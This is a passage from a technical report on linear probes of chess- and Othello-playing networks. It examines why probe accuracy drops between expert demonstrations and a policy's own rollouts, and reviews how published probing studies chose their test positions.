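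In chess it is usually much simpler to let the policy play and label its positions from the rules. The probe's error on a sample of these rollouts then estimates $\mathrm{err}_R$ without importance weights. Importance weighting is more useful when labels on the new distribution are expensive, as an expert's written assessment of each position might be. It can't supply a human rating for a game the policy played, but it can estimate how well a rating probe would do on human games with a different mix of openings.

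### Four causes of a transfer gap

The *transfer gap* is a probe's accuracy on its training distribution minus its accuracy on another distribution. A gap of 15 points could mean either that the network no longer represents the feature, or that it still represents it well but the probe is reading something else.

**The probe relied on a correlated feature.** This can happen even when the activations contain the feature the researcher wanted. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain why. Researchers usually train linear probes with a penalty on large weights. A feature that varies little across the activations needs large weights to have any effect on the probe's answer, so it costs more to use. Written in terms of directions $j$ rescaled to equal variance, the penalty is

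$$\tau \sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the weight on direction $j$, $\lambda_j$ is that direction's original variance and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the rook signal has 25 times the variance of the castling signal, using the castling signal to the same extent costs 25 times as much. Training by gradient descent without a penalty has a similar preference when the probe can separate the training examples perfectly.

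Holstege and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which a misleading feature agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples and 50% of the test examples. The misleading feature was five times as large as the true one. An ordinary probe did well in training but badly on the test data, because it relied mainly on the misleading feature and used random noise in the other dimensions to fit the 10% of training examples where that feature disagreed with the label. *Whitening* the data first, which gives every direction the same variance and removes correlations between them, made test accuracy nearly perfect as long as there were fewer noise dimensions than training examples. A chess probe with 512 dimensions and thousands of training games is less able to fit noise than the probes in the worst cases of this experiment, though neighboring positions from one game are too similar to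 count as separate examples.

**The network itself failed to compute the feature correctly.** A history-input policy may work out the board less reliably in unfamiliar games, so the probe may read the network's internal board correctly and still get the real board wrong. An illegal move is weak evidence of an incorrect internal board, since Balogh and Jelasity found only a limited causal connection between the boards their probes read and the moves their networks predicted. A probe at one fixed layer could also miss a feature that the network computes in a later layer. In late-game positions, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer of their Othello network than the complete correct board. A researcher should therefore check several layers before concluding that the network failed to compute the feature.

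**The mix of label values changed.** Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a board probe gets 99.9% of empty squares right and 98% of occupied ones. Its accuracy is 98.95% with 32 pieces on the board and 99.5% with 12. If the policy trades pieces sooner than people do, the probe will score higher on the policy's rollouts than on human games at the same move number, even though it is no better at reading either kind of square. A change in the mix can therefore hide a real loss of accuracy or create an apparent one. Reporting accuracy separately for each label value exposes the problem.

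A similar breakdown works for correlated features. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) separates examples into a majority group, where the correlated feature gives the right answer, and a minority group, where it gives the wrong one. In its example, a collection of celebrity photographs has very few blond men, so classifiers typically learn to use "man" as evidence against blond hair. If castling and the rook agree in 95% of demonstration positions and 80% of rollout positions, a castling probe that is right in all of those positions and in a share $s$ of the others has an accuracy of $(95 + 5s)\%$ on demonstrations and $(80 + 20s)\%$ on rollouts. If $s$ is the same in both, the transfer gap is $15(1-s)$ percentage points.

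**The probe had too few training examples of some values.** A board probe learns a separate set of weights for each type of piece on each square, including combinations that rarely occur, such as a black king on a1. Ten thousand human games may contain only a few positions with that combination, several of them from the same endgame. A policy that can't resign may reach such endgames much more often. The network could represent the king on a1 accurately even though the probe has had too few examples to learn that representation. If this is the cause, training the probe on more demonstrations that contain the rare value should reduce the accuracy gap. This should help less if the probe has learned a correlated feature, unless the new examples also break the correlation.

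### The refit test

The *refit test* checks whether the lost accuracy comes back when the researcher trains a new probe on rollout activations and tests it on separate rollouts. The new probe should have the same design as the old one, read the same layer and be trained on about as many games. If the new probe is accurate, the activations still contain the information in a form that this type of probe can use. The table applies the test to the castling example.

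| | Old probe, demonstrations | Old probe, rollouts | Refit probe, rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network encodes only the rook | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| Network encodes both, old probe reads the rook | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| Network encodes both, old probe is right in 60% of disagreements | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| Network encodes both, old probe reads castling | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The old probe scores the same in the first two rows, so the transfer gap can't distinguish them, but the refit probe's score can. If the activations encode only the rook, no probe can do better than 80%, because castled and uncastled positions produce the same activation. If they also encode castling, the refit probe can learn to read it. The 100% figure is for a probe that reads castling perfectly. Learning to do that should be easier on rollouts, because four times as many training positions separate castling from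 the rook.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, made this kind of comparison on language models. Their probes predicted whether a model's answer was correct, with a score of 1 for the best possible ranking of answers and 0 for chance. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on a middle layer scored 0.63 when its training and test questions came from the same dataset. The score fell to 0.32 when the training data came from a single dataset with a different task. Linear probes could still do well when trained and tested on each dataset separately, so the activations still contained the information, but their relationship to correctness had changed. Doubling or quadrupling the training data brought only small and inconsistent improvements on unfamiliar datasets, which suggests that a shortage of examples wasn't the main cause of the drop.

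They also found that the choice of layer mattered much more after the change than before it. Averaged over two models, probes on a middle layer scored 0.58 on familiar data and 0.25 after training on different tasks, while probes on the last layer scored 0.52 and −0.05. A researcher who picks the layer with the best accuracy on demonstrations could easily pick one that transfers badly. However, correctness in language is a much less definite label than the contents of a square, and the datasets differed more than two collections of chess games normally would.

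*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* also compares transferred probes with probes trained directly on the test distribution. The transferred probes performed nearly as well on three datasets of deceptive text when their input was limited to a small selection of the training activations' principal components. Principal components are directions ranked by how much the data varies along them. Discarding most directions seems to conflict with whitening, which strengthens the ones with little variance. Either method could help if the feature lies in the directions it keeps or strengthens, and I know of no reason to expect the same method to work best for every board feature.

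A third probe, trained on demonstrations and rollouts together, tests whether a single probe can do well on both, which the refit test does not show. If no single probe can, even though the old probe does well on demonstrations and the refit probe does well on rollouts, then Ben-David and colleagues' term $\lambda$ is large and the network encodes the feature differently in the two kinds of game. If the combined probe does well on both, the network has a common encoding that the old probe did not learn.

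A successful refit doesn't by itself identify the cause of the gap, because refitting improves both a probe that relied on the rook and a probe that had seen too few examples. Refitting may barely change the score if the mix of values has changed, just as it would if information had really been lost. Telling these cases apart requires separate accuracies for each group and value.

### Could the refit probe compute the feature itself?

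A high refit score could also mean that the probe computed the feature itself from information about the moves. In the notation that Karvonen's network reads, kingside castling appears as "O-O". If the network's activations preserve the fact that White played this move, a probe can detect castling even if the network hasn't computed it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) state more generally, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, that if the activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

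Baselines can show how much of the score might come from this source. One baseline is the same kind of probe trained on an untrained network, using the same rollouts. In Nanda and colleagues' Othello experiments, such a probe got 34% to 37% of squares right, compared with up to 99.6% for the trained network. But always guessing each square's most common content at each move number, without using a network, got 61.8%. An untrained network can therefore be too weak a baseline, so it makes sense to also report the accuracy of guessing from the move number.

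For history-input policies, a stricter check is an input-only probe, which has the same design but takes the moves themselves, coded as numbers, as input. For castling, this probe only needs to detect whether White castled earlier, so it could be right nearly every time. A refit score of 100% would then be weak evidence about what the network computes. The comparison is more informative for the piece on d4, because a linear probe can't easily work out the result of a long series of moves and captures. The input-only score must also be measured on rollouts, because the feature may be easier or harder to work out from the moves in one kind of game than in the other.

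Hewitt and Liang used *control tasks* to measure how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the task only by memorizing words. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but made the probe far better at memorizing, which is a good reason to keep the refit probe linear.

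Most chess positions never repeat, so they need a different control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to steps in a language model's written reasoning. One of its controls gives every state at the same step a single random label, which a probe can learn only by recognizing the step. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same step, so a probe can still learn how common each label is at that step, but not which states the labels belong to. In a game, move numbers could replace steps. White is more likely to have castled by move 20 than by move 5, and a probe that had learned only this would do no better on the real castling labels than on the shuffled ones.

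Subtracting the control-task score makes sense if that score reflects only the probe's ability to memorize, but it also depends on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption because its own method reached 74.48% on random tags and so would have looked the least selective, although other tests indicated the opposite. Similarly, Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe on the second layer of their language model was 0.6 points less accurate than on the first but 5.4 points more selective, perhaps because word identity was easier to read from the first layer. Move numbers and individual moves may likewise be easier to read from activations in one kind of game than in another. The control therefore has to be run separately on demonstrations and rollouts, and if the refit probe's control score rises along with its real score, the recovery is less convincing.

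## Which positions published probing studies have used

Researchers train most published probes of game-playing networks on recorded or randomly generated games, then test them on more games from the same source. None of the seven studies compared in this section appears to report a probe's accuracy on games the policy itself played.

Three of the seven studies have not appeared earlier in this report. In *MetaOthello* (2026), Chawla, Hall and Lovato trained networks on random games of Othello and of variants with altered rules, including one in which captured discs disappear instead of changing color. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for representations of future moves in the network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) concerns absolute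 pins, in which a piece can't leave a line because its own king would then be in check. The network in that study rates each possible move instead of giving it a probability, so it acts as a policy only when combined with a rule that picks the best-rated move.

| Study | Policy and its training data | Probe training positions | Probe test positions | Headline accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Othello networks trained on 20 million random games or about 112,000 human games | 80% of activation–label pairs | The other 20% | 98.3% of squares (random), 90.6% (human), nonlinear probe |
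| Nanda and colleagues | Li and colleagues' random-game network | 3.5 million games | 1,000 held-out games | 99.6% of squares |
| Karvonen | Chess network, 16 million Lichess games | 10,000 other human games | 10,000 further human games | 99.6% of squares |
| Balogh and Jelasity | 24 chess networks; the figures here are for next-token training on 16 million Lichess games | 50,000 games from the policy's training set | 15,000 unseen games | 97.0% of squares, 91.8% of pieces |
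| Chawla and colleagues | Othello variants, 20 million random games of each | 80,000 new random games | 20,000 more | No single figure; varies by layer and variant |
| Jenner and colleagues | Leela, trained on the search results of an earlier version | Filtered chess puzzles | Puzzles from the same filtered set | 92% for the square where the player's next move but one lands |
| *Linear Pin Representations* | Chess network trained on Stockfish's evaluations | Not stated in the abstract | Not stated in the abstract | Above three baselines; no figure in the abstract |

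*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) trained networks similar to the random-game Othello network in the table, also on random legal moves, and found that a linear probe could read the board with near-perfect accuracy on held-out data. The probe worked even on a single-layer network.

### Probes and the policy's own games

Of the six studies whose probe data are known, none seems to report probe accuracy on the policy's own games, though two came close. Karvonen ran the player-skill probe on 4,000 games that began with random moves, but those games had no true ratings to score it against. Balogh and Jelasity used a board probe to guide an adversary in live games against their policies. They checked whether the policies' illegal moves would have been legal on the board the probe decoded, but not how many squares the probe got right.

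Most of the studies tested whether a network that sees only moves represents the board at all, and these choices suit that purpose. But a probe's high score on human games does not show how well it would track the board in games where the network chooses the moves.

The gap in the evidence may matter less for networks trained on random games. If such a network learned to give every legal move the correct probability and then sampled its moves, its games would have the same distribution as its training games. Chawla and colleagues measured how close their networks came to this with the score

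$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)}{\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, U)},$$

where $P$ is the true distribution of the next move, $Q$ is the network's, $U$ gives equal probability to all 65 possible moves, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A perfect network scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. The network for ordinary Othello scored 0.995.

With a score of 0.995, the network's games could still drift from random games. With ten legal moves, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,U)$ is $\ln 6.5$, or about 1.87, so this score corresponds to a divergence of roughly 0.009 per move, or about 0.56 over a 60-move game. Total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence, so the distance between the network's games and random games is at most about 0.53, and probably smaller.

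The rule for picking moves could easily matter more than the network's errors. If ten legal moves are almost equally likely and the policy always plays the most likely one, its distance from random play at that decision is 0.9.

### What "held out" means

A held-out test set usually consists of new games from the same source, which keeps the probe from scoring well by memorizing particular games. But the players, the mix of openings and the typical game length stay the same, so the test doesn't measure how the probe performs when these change.

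The studies also differ in which games they held out from network and probe training. Balogh and Jelasity, unlike Karvonen, trained their probes on games the network had learned from, then tested them on games new to both the network and the probe. If a network processes memorized games differently from new ones, a probe trained this way could lose some accuracy on the test set. Such a loss seems more likely for their networks trained on 500,000 games than for the one trained on 16 million.

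Chawla and colleagues drew new random games for their probes and held out a fifth of the games for testing. They also used accuracy on the held-out games to decide when to stop training each probe, so that accuracy is probably slightly too high. Nanda and colleagues avoided this by using 512 games to decide when to stop training and a separate 1,000 for the final test.

New games can repeat positions from the training games. In Othello there are only 1,396 ways to play the first five moves, so a typical five-move opening appears dozens of times in a training set of 80,000 random games, and nearly every test game will begin with positions from that set. Five moves out of about 60 can't raise the probe's average accuracy much, but its accuracy on those early moves is a poor guide to its accuracy on unfamiliar positions.

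### Squares, pieces and whole boards

Under square accuracy, a probe gets credit for every empty square it recognizes as empty. *Piece accuracy*, as Balogh and Jelasity define it, counts only squares that hold a piece or that the probe predicts to hold one. For their network trained on Lichess games to predict the next token, square accuracy was 97.0% and piece accuracy was 91.8%.

Both figures describe the same mistakes. Every wrong square belongs to the set used for piece accuracy, because the probe can't be wrong about a square that is empty and that it predicts to be empty. If a position has $E$ wrong squares, and $U$ squares hold a piece or a predicted piece, then

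$$\text{square accuracy} = 1 - \frac{E}{64}, \qquad \text{piece accuracy} = 1 - \frac{E}{U}.$$

A square accuracy of 97.0% means about 1.9 wrong squares per position. Dividing 1.9 by the piece error of 8.2% gives an average $U$ of roughly 24, which is a plausible number of pieces for a position taken from anywhere in a game.

The formula shows why square accuracy can hide a decline late in the game. Two wrong squares always give a square accuracy of 96.9%, but piece accuracy is 93.8% when $U$ is 32 and 83.3% when $U$ is 12. Balogh and Jelasity found that their probes got steadily worse at identifying pieces as games went on, while square accuracy stayed high because so many squares were empty. When they gave piece squares between 2 and 20 times as much weight during probe training, piece accuracy rose a little and square accuracy fell slightly.

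Scores for individual pieces also avoid the problem. Karvonen reports F1 scores, which combine how often the probe is right when it predicts a piece with the share of real pieces it finds. For the larger network, these ranged from 0.983 for the opponent's king to 0.998 for several of the player's own pieces. A probe on an untrained network scored 0.82 on empty squares but only 0.47 to 0.67 on pieces.

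Even a very high square accuracy leaves a fair number of boards with a mistake somewhere. If errors on the 64 squares were independent, 99.6% accuracy per square would mean that

$$0.996^{64} \approx 0.77,$$

or 77% of boards, were entirely correct. At the 97.0% accuracy of Balogh and Jelasity's network, the figure would be only 14%. Two square accuracies less than three points apart can correspond to very different chances of reading the whole position correctly.

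Errors probably aren't independent. For example, a probe that predicts a knight on its old square instead of its new one gets two squares wrong. If all errors came in such pairs, 99.6% square accuracy would leave about 88% of boards fully correct. Without any assumption about how errors cluster, the share is between 74.4%, if no board has more than one wrong square, and 99.6%, if a few boards are wrong on every square. A researcher who has the probe's predictions can count the correct boards, and the result would be worth reporting alongside square accuracy.

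### Different probes on the same games

Balogh and Jelasity trained their networks on the same Lichess collection as Karvonen, but their probe made more than seven times as many errors per square, so the source of the games can't explain the difference. They read the last layer, whereas Karvonen compared all layers and got the best result from layer 12 of 16. Karvonen also used "mine" and "yours" labels, while Balogh and Jelasity used the harder "white" and "black" ones. The networks differed in size and notation too, so we can't tell how much each choice contributed.

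Some of the figures in Balogh and Jelasity's paper are much better because the probe and the network were trained together. In these runs, training adjusted the network's activations both to predict moves and to make the board easier to read. For the Lichess network, piece accuracy rose from 91.8% to 99.99%, while the rate of legal moves barely changed, from 99.85% to 99.83%. A jointly trained probe's accuracy shows that training can make a network's activations reveal the board, but it doesn't show how well an ordinary imitation policy represents the board.

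### Positions from outside the policy's training data

The 92% figure for Leela comes from an unusually selective set of positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move, and removed those that a smaller version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained.

The study had good reasons to filter out easy puzzles and those where Leela chose the wrong move. Easy puzzles may not require looking ahead, and when Leela chooses the wrong move, it's unclear which continuation a probe should look for. But the filter removed the positions in which Leela was least likely to represent the right continuation. It also increased, from 47% to 83%, the share of puzzles in which the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because it captured a sacrificed piece. The study's results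 were weaker when the reply landed on a different square.

The probe predicted where the player's second move would land, given the square of the first. It was right 92% of the time, compared with only 15% for a probe on a randomly initialized network, so Leela's activations clearly contain relevant information. However, the 92% was measured on difficult puzzles that Leela solved, and accuracy would likely be lower in ordinary positions.

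These puzzles also differ from Leela's training data. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* notes that all Lichess puzzles come from real games, whereas this version of Leela learned from an earlier version's search results. So the puzzles are neither demonstration positions nor rollouts.

AlphaZero, the chess program that inspired Leela, learned from games it played against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) probed it on positions from human games and found many familiar chess concepts. This suggests that probing can work on positions from a source the network didn't train on. The study didn't test whether probes transfer from one source to another, because its probes were both trained and tested on human positions.

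### Human and random Othello games

Li and colleagues found that board probes did much worse on the Othello network trained on human games than on the one trained on random games. The best nonlinear probe got 9.4% of squares wrong on the human-game network and 1.7% on the random-game network. Karvonen reports that Nanda and colleagues also got poor results with their linear methods on the human-game network.

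One explanation is that there were too few human games. One network trained on about 112,000 of them, while the other trained on nearly 180 times as many random games. Another explanation is that human games vary too little. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so a network can predict their choices without learning what would happen after moves they never play. A network trained on random games has to handle many more kinds of position.

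Karvonen tested the first explanation by moving to chess, for which far more human games are available. The dataset of 16 million Lichess games was about 120 times the size of the human Othello collection, and the board probe reached 99.6% accuracy. This result shows that a network doesn't need random games to develop an accurate representation of the board. It doesn't isolate the effect of quantity, because the game, the notation and the players also changed.

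Balogh and Jelasity offer a closer comparison because they trained chess networks of the same design on different collections. The figures below are for networks trained to predict the next token, with probes trained afterward.

| Training games | Square accuracy | Piece accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 84.2% | 60.1% |
| 500,000 human | 90.1% | 74.7% |
| 2 million random | 91.8% | 78.6% |
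| 10 million random | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| 8 million Stockfish | 96.4% | 88.6% |
| 16 million human | 97.0% | 91.8% |

When one network was trained on 500,000 human games and another on 500,000 random games, the probe did better on the network trained on human games. Increasing the number of random games to 10 million raised piece accuracy by 28 points. Both results suggest that Li and colleagues' poor score was due to the number of training games.

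The comparison between human and random games is weakened because each probe was tested on the kind of game its network had learned from, and human positions may be easier to guess. Random games were also longer, averaging 97 moves compared with 75 for human games, so they contained more of the late positions where probes do worst. But the extra length also gave the random-game network about 29% more moves to learn from.

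Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven types of language model on different amounts of Li and colleagues' data. With 20,000 games, a GPT-2 model not pretrained on language made illegal predictions 17.7% of the time on human games and 26.8% on random ones. All seven types made fewer errors on human games at this size, whether or not they were pretrained. GPT-2's error rate on random games was still 10.4% with 2 million games but fell below 0.1% with the full collection. Its error rate with all the human games was 5.6%.

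Legal moves are only indirect evidence about board representations. A network can often make a legal move by following a common pattern, without keeping track of the whole board, and this is probably easier in human games. Yuan and Søgaard also aligned different models' activations with a linear transformation and measured how similar they were. Neither human nor random games consistently produced greater similarity. For GPT-2 and BART the score was 81.4% on human games and 93.1% on random games, but for GPT-2 and Mistral it was 90.3% and 77.2%. These scores are also only indirect evidence, because two models can have similar activations without either one representing the board accurately.

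I think the small number of games explains most of the poor probe accuracy on the human-game network. The variety of games may still affect how well a network handles positions unlike those in its training data. Vafa and colleagues found that the random-game network was far better at treating identical boards alike, but they tested the same two networks, which were trained on very different amounts of data, so their result can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

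In their section on probes, Li and colleagues explain how they divided the activations but not which games produced them. If they used the same games for both networks, at least one network was processing unfamiliar games, which could also account for part of the accuracy difference in the original comparison.

A more direct experiment would be to train an Othello network on about 112,000 random games and probe it on both kinds of game. If the network's error on random games was close to 9.4% or higher, the number of games would be enough to explain the poor result. If the error was much lower, variety would be the more likely explanation.

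## Experiments that test a probe on positions it was not trained on

No published study seems to have trained a board probe on expert games and then tested it on the imitating policy's own games. The closest experiments change something else, such as the pieces' starting arrangement, the rules of the game, or the agent that collects the data. In chess, probes for strategic concepts lost between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points on positions from games with a shuffled starting arrangement. In robotics, one study applied a probe trained on demonstrations to a policy's own rollouts, but its score measures how well the probe detects failures, not how accurately it decodes a known feature.

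### Chess concepts after a shuffled start

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, trained probes on standard chess and tested them on Chess960, a variant that starts with the pieces behind the pawns shuffled. They probed a 270-million-parameter transformer from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), which plays standard chess at grandmaster level but struggles in Chess960. The model's input is a FEN string followed by a move, and each of its 18 layers produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of 79 tokens.

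The probes covered six strategic concepts: knight outposts, open files and diagonals, center control, pawn play in the center, and pawn advances on the queenside and on the kingside. A knight outpost is a knight deep in the opponent's position with a pawn protecting it. The standard positions came from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 positions that experts labeled by theme. For Chess960, the researchers collected 240 positions from high-level games, 40 for each concept, and had players rated above 2200 annotate them.

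Lomasov and colleagues used three kinds of probe. A *concept vector* is a direction along which positions with the concept should score higher than positions without it, and training favors vectors with few nonzero weights. Logistic regression is a linear classifier, also trained to favor few nonzero weights. Both use only the token from which the network rates the move. The third probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, uses all 79 tokens. The table gives the percentage accuracy for knight outposts and the unweighted average over the six concepts.

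| Training → test positions | Outposts, concept vector | Outposts, logistic | Outposts, all tokens | Average, concept vector | Average, logistic | Average, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard → standard | 83.6 | 79.6 | 62.3 | 82.1 | 76.5 | 62.5 |
| Standard → Chess960 | 72.4 | 67.9 | 53.1 | 73.9 | 69.3 | 55.1 |
| Both → both | 82.2 | 78.1 | 62.4 | 82.8 | 75.4 | 64.1 |
| Chess960 → Chess960 | 72.5 | 58.9 | 56.0 | 72.0 | 65.3 | 59.5 |

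The accuracies reported in the paper fall by an average of 7.6 points from standard chess to Chess960, less than the 10 to 20% drop stated in the paper. The losses range from 1.45 points for center control to 11.68 points for knight outposts, both with logistic regression. Only four of the 18 combinations of concept and probe lost 10 points or more. Even as a share of the original accuracy, the largest loss is 15%.

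The loss for any single concept is also uncertain. If the test used 40 Chess960 positions with the concept and 40 without it, an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of about 5 points, so a drop of 1.45 points would be indistinguishable from no drop. But accuracy fell in all 18 combinations, which is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the three probes shared the same positions and their results therefore aren't independent.

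The concept vectors beat logistic regression in every row, which may only reflect how the two are scored. A concept vector has no cutoff, so its accuracy is presumably the share of pairs in which the position with the concept gets the higher score. Ranking a pair is easier than classifying one position. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, classifying 76.5% of positions correctly corresponds to ranking about 85% of pairs correctly. The higher scores are therefore weak support for the paper's suggestion that sparse representations transfer better. (A vector of zeros minimizes the training formula for concept vectors as printed, so the code presumably adds a constraint that the paper leaves out.)

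### Did the network memorize, or did the test change?

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns instead of understanding the concepts. That is one possible reason for the drop, but the two sets of positions also came from different games, and different people chose and labeled them. If the Chess960 annotators had a slightly different idea of center control, a probe would lose accuracy even if the network represented both sets equally well. As a control, these annotators could also label a new set of standard positions. If the probes lost seven points on those too, the shuffled start wouldn't be the cause.

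The choice of negative examples could matter as much. The paper describes them only as boards "without the concept" and doesn't explain how the researchers chose them. If the negatives are positions that illustrate other concepts, some labels are probably wrong, because a position that an expert picked to illustrate center control can easily also contain a knight outpost. If they came from ordinary games, a probe could score well by recognizing the kind of position that experts select for a test suite. In either case, a difference between the standard and Chess960 negatives could produce a transfer gap by itself.

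The probes might also be detecting the move the network chose, since the activations were recorded with that move as part of the input. If the network pushes its a-pawn in many positions labeled as queenside pawn advances, a probe could do well by detecting a queenside pawn move. In Chess960, where the network plays worse, it may choose such moves less often. The probe would then lose accuracy because the policy's choices had changed, whether or not the network represented the position differently.

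A probe given only the FEN string and the move would show how much of the accuracy could come from these sources, but the paper reports no such baseline. This baseline would also help to interpret the differences between layers. Accuracy was highest in layers 2 and 5, at roughly 70 to 85%, and typically fell to between 50 and 65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as the network's later layers moving away from human concepts. The early layers may also score higher because they are closest to the input, where piece placement and the chosen move should be easiest to read.

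### Forty positions are too few for a refit

Training new probes on Chess960 resembles the refit test, except that the new probes were trained on very few examples. The new logistic probes did worse than the transferred ones for all six concepts, the new concept vectors did better for three and worse for three, and the new probes that read all tokens did better for all six.

Lomasov and colleagues suggest that Chess960 positions are inherently harder for the network to interpret. The small sample is at least as plausible an explanation. With five-fold cross-validation, each probe is trained on about 32 positions that contain the concept. If the training set also includes 32 that don't, it has 64 examples in 1,024 dimensions, and a linear probe can almost always separate them perfectly, whatever their labels. A penalty on the weights reduces this overfitting but can't make up for the lack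 of examples.

The researchers could easily check this by drawing 40 standard positions for each concept, training new probes on those alone, and seeing whether accuracy falls from 76.5% to about 65%. If it did, we could conclude little about the network from the low Chess960 score.

The probe that reads all tokens provides some evidence that the activations still contain the information on Chess960 positions. Its average rose from 55.1% after transfer to 59.5% after training on Chess960, despite the small sample. At least some of its transfer gap therefore seems to come from what it learned on standard positions. Training on both sets also produced high averages, but those tests mixed standard and Chess960 positions. A separate score for the Chess960 positions would show whether one probe can handle both.

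### Editing an Othello board

Researchers can also test a probe by changing the activations. If a probe has found the directions the network uses to represent the board, moving an activation along one of them should change the network's moves predictably. A probe that only reads a correlated feature may be just as accurate on familiar positions but fail this test.

Li and colleagues ran the test on their random-game Othello network, including on boards that no legal game can reach. Starting from a legal partial game, they adjusted the activations by gradient descent until their nonlinear probe predicted a different state for one chosen square. They repeated this at every layer from the fourth to the eighth. They then counted the illegal moves among the network's $N$ most probable moves and added the number of legal moves missing from them, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the edited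 board.

For 1,000 edits that led to reachable boards, the average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without the edit. For another 1,000 that led to unreachable boards, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59. Each illegal move in the top $N$ displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and at most 6% of the edits to reachable boards and 3% of the edits to unreachable ones produced any error.

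This is strong evidence that the probe's directions still work for unusual boards, but much weaker evidence that the probe can read the board in unusual games. No sequence of moves leads to those boards, so the network never processed a game that reached one. It processed a legal game, in which it had presumably tracked the board well, and the experiment then edited one square. An unfamiliar game might cause the network to lose track of the board, and this experiment can't detect that.

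Edits can also have side effects. Baldwin's *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* gives an example from a similar network trained on 5 million random games. It uses a linear probe that read the board with over 97% accuracy in layers 5 to 8. Baldwin changed the corner square A1 from white to black, which should not have affected the legal moves. But the network gave a low probability to B4, a legal move, as if B2, the square diagonally next to A1, had turned black too.

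The probe's directions for the two squares overlapped. If $w_{A1}$ and $w_{B2}$ are the directions for "black" on each square, adding $\gamma\,w_{A1}$ to the activation changes the probe's score for a black disc on B2 by

$$\gamma\, w_{B2}\cdot w_{A1}.$$

The change is zero only if the directions are at right angles. Baldwin found that directions for neighboring squares were generally more similar than directions for distant ones.

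Baldwin offers two explanations. The network may represent A1 and B2 with overlapping directions, or it may keep them separate and the probe may have mixed them because B2 helps to predict A1 in the training games. The rules of Othello make this correlation likely. A player who moves to A1 has to trap a line of opposing discs, and one of the three possible lines passes through B2. Trapping that line gives B2 the same color as A1.

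Testing the probe on other games can help distinguish the explanations. If the probe relies on B2 as a clue to A1, its accuracy on A1 should fall in games where the two squares differ in color more often. A researcher could also train a new probe on positions where the colors of the two squares are uncorrelated. If the new direction for A1 no longer affected B2, the old overlap would have come from the first probe's training positions, not from the network.

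Editing the entire board reduces the problem of side effects, since the edit specifies every square. Baldwin used the pseudoinverse of the probe's weight matrix to turn a board from a different game into an activation vector, then substituted that vector for the network's own. In about 28,000 tests, the substitution worked best after layers 4 and 5. In Baldwin's examples, the network still clearly separated legal from illegal moves, though its probabilities weren't perfect. The substituted boards came from ordinary random games, so only the activations were unusual.

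### Games with a bias toward one corner

Baldwin trained a second network on deliberately biased games. Each game favored one of the four corners. About 80% of the time, the players made the legal move that ranked highest for that corner, and otherwise they chose a legal move at random. The network's moves were legal 99.8% of the time on new biased games and 98.6% of the time on unbiased ones. Linear board probes did well on this network, but Baldwin doesn't report training a board probe on biased games and testing it on unbiased ones. That experiment would have been close to a test of transfer from expert games to unfamiliar positions.

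A probe for the preferred corner was right up to 99% of the time, but a similar probe reached 93% on the original network, which had trained only on unbiased games. Discs cluster near the preferred corner, so a probe can largely infer the preference from the board even if the network has no separate representation of it. The six-point difference suggests that the second network may represent the preference itself, though it may also just make the relevant parts of the board easier to read.

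When Baldwin tried to change a top-left preference to top-right, the edit changed the most probable move, but the network still gave the old corner a higher probability than most other legal moves. The edit immediately disturbed the board state that the probes decoded, and later layers gradually restored it. Human chess games contain many similar correlations, since a player's opening habits affect where the pieces go. A probe for skill or playing style could therefore depend heavily on the board and transfer badly to a policy that reaches different positions.

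Baldwin also ran the preference probes on unbiased games, and the probes' readings varied during the game. These games have no preferred corner, so there is no correct answer to check the readings against, as was also the case with Karvonen's skill probe.

In an appendix, Baldwin tested "zero-shot transfer" between layers rather than positions, by applying a probe trained on one layer to another layer's activations. Probes from the other layers were more accurate on layer 6 than on their own layers. They had learned useful directions even from layers where the network represented the board less completely, so many of their errors on those layers probably came from the activations rather than the probes.

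The same reasoning could help explain a transfer gap between two kinds of game. If a probe trained on rollouts is more accurate on demonstrations than on the rollouts themselves, it has learned directions that work, and its errors on rollouts more likely come from the network's representation of the board or from a harder mix of positions.

### When one history has two boards

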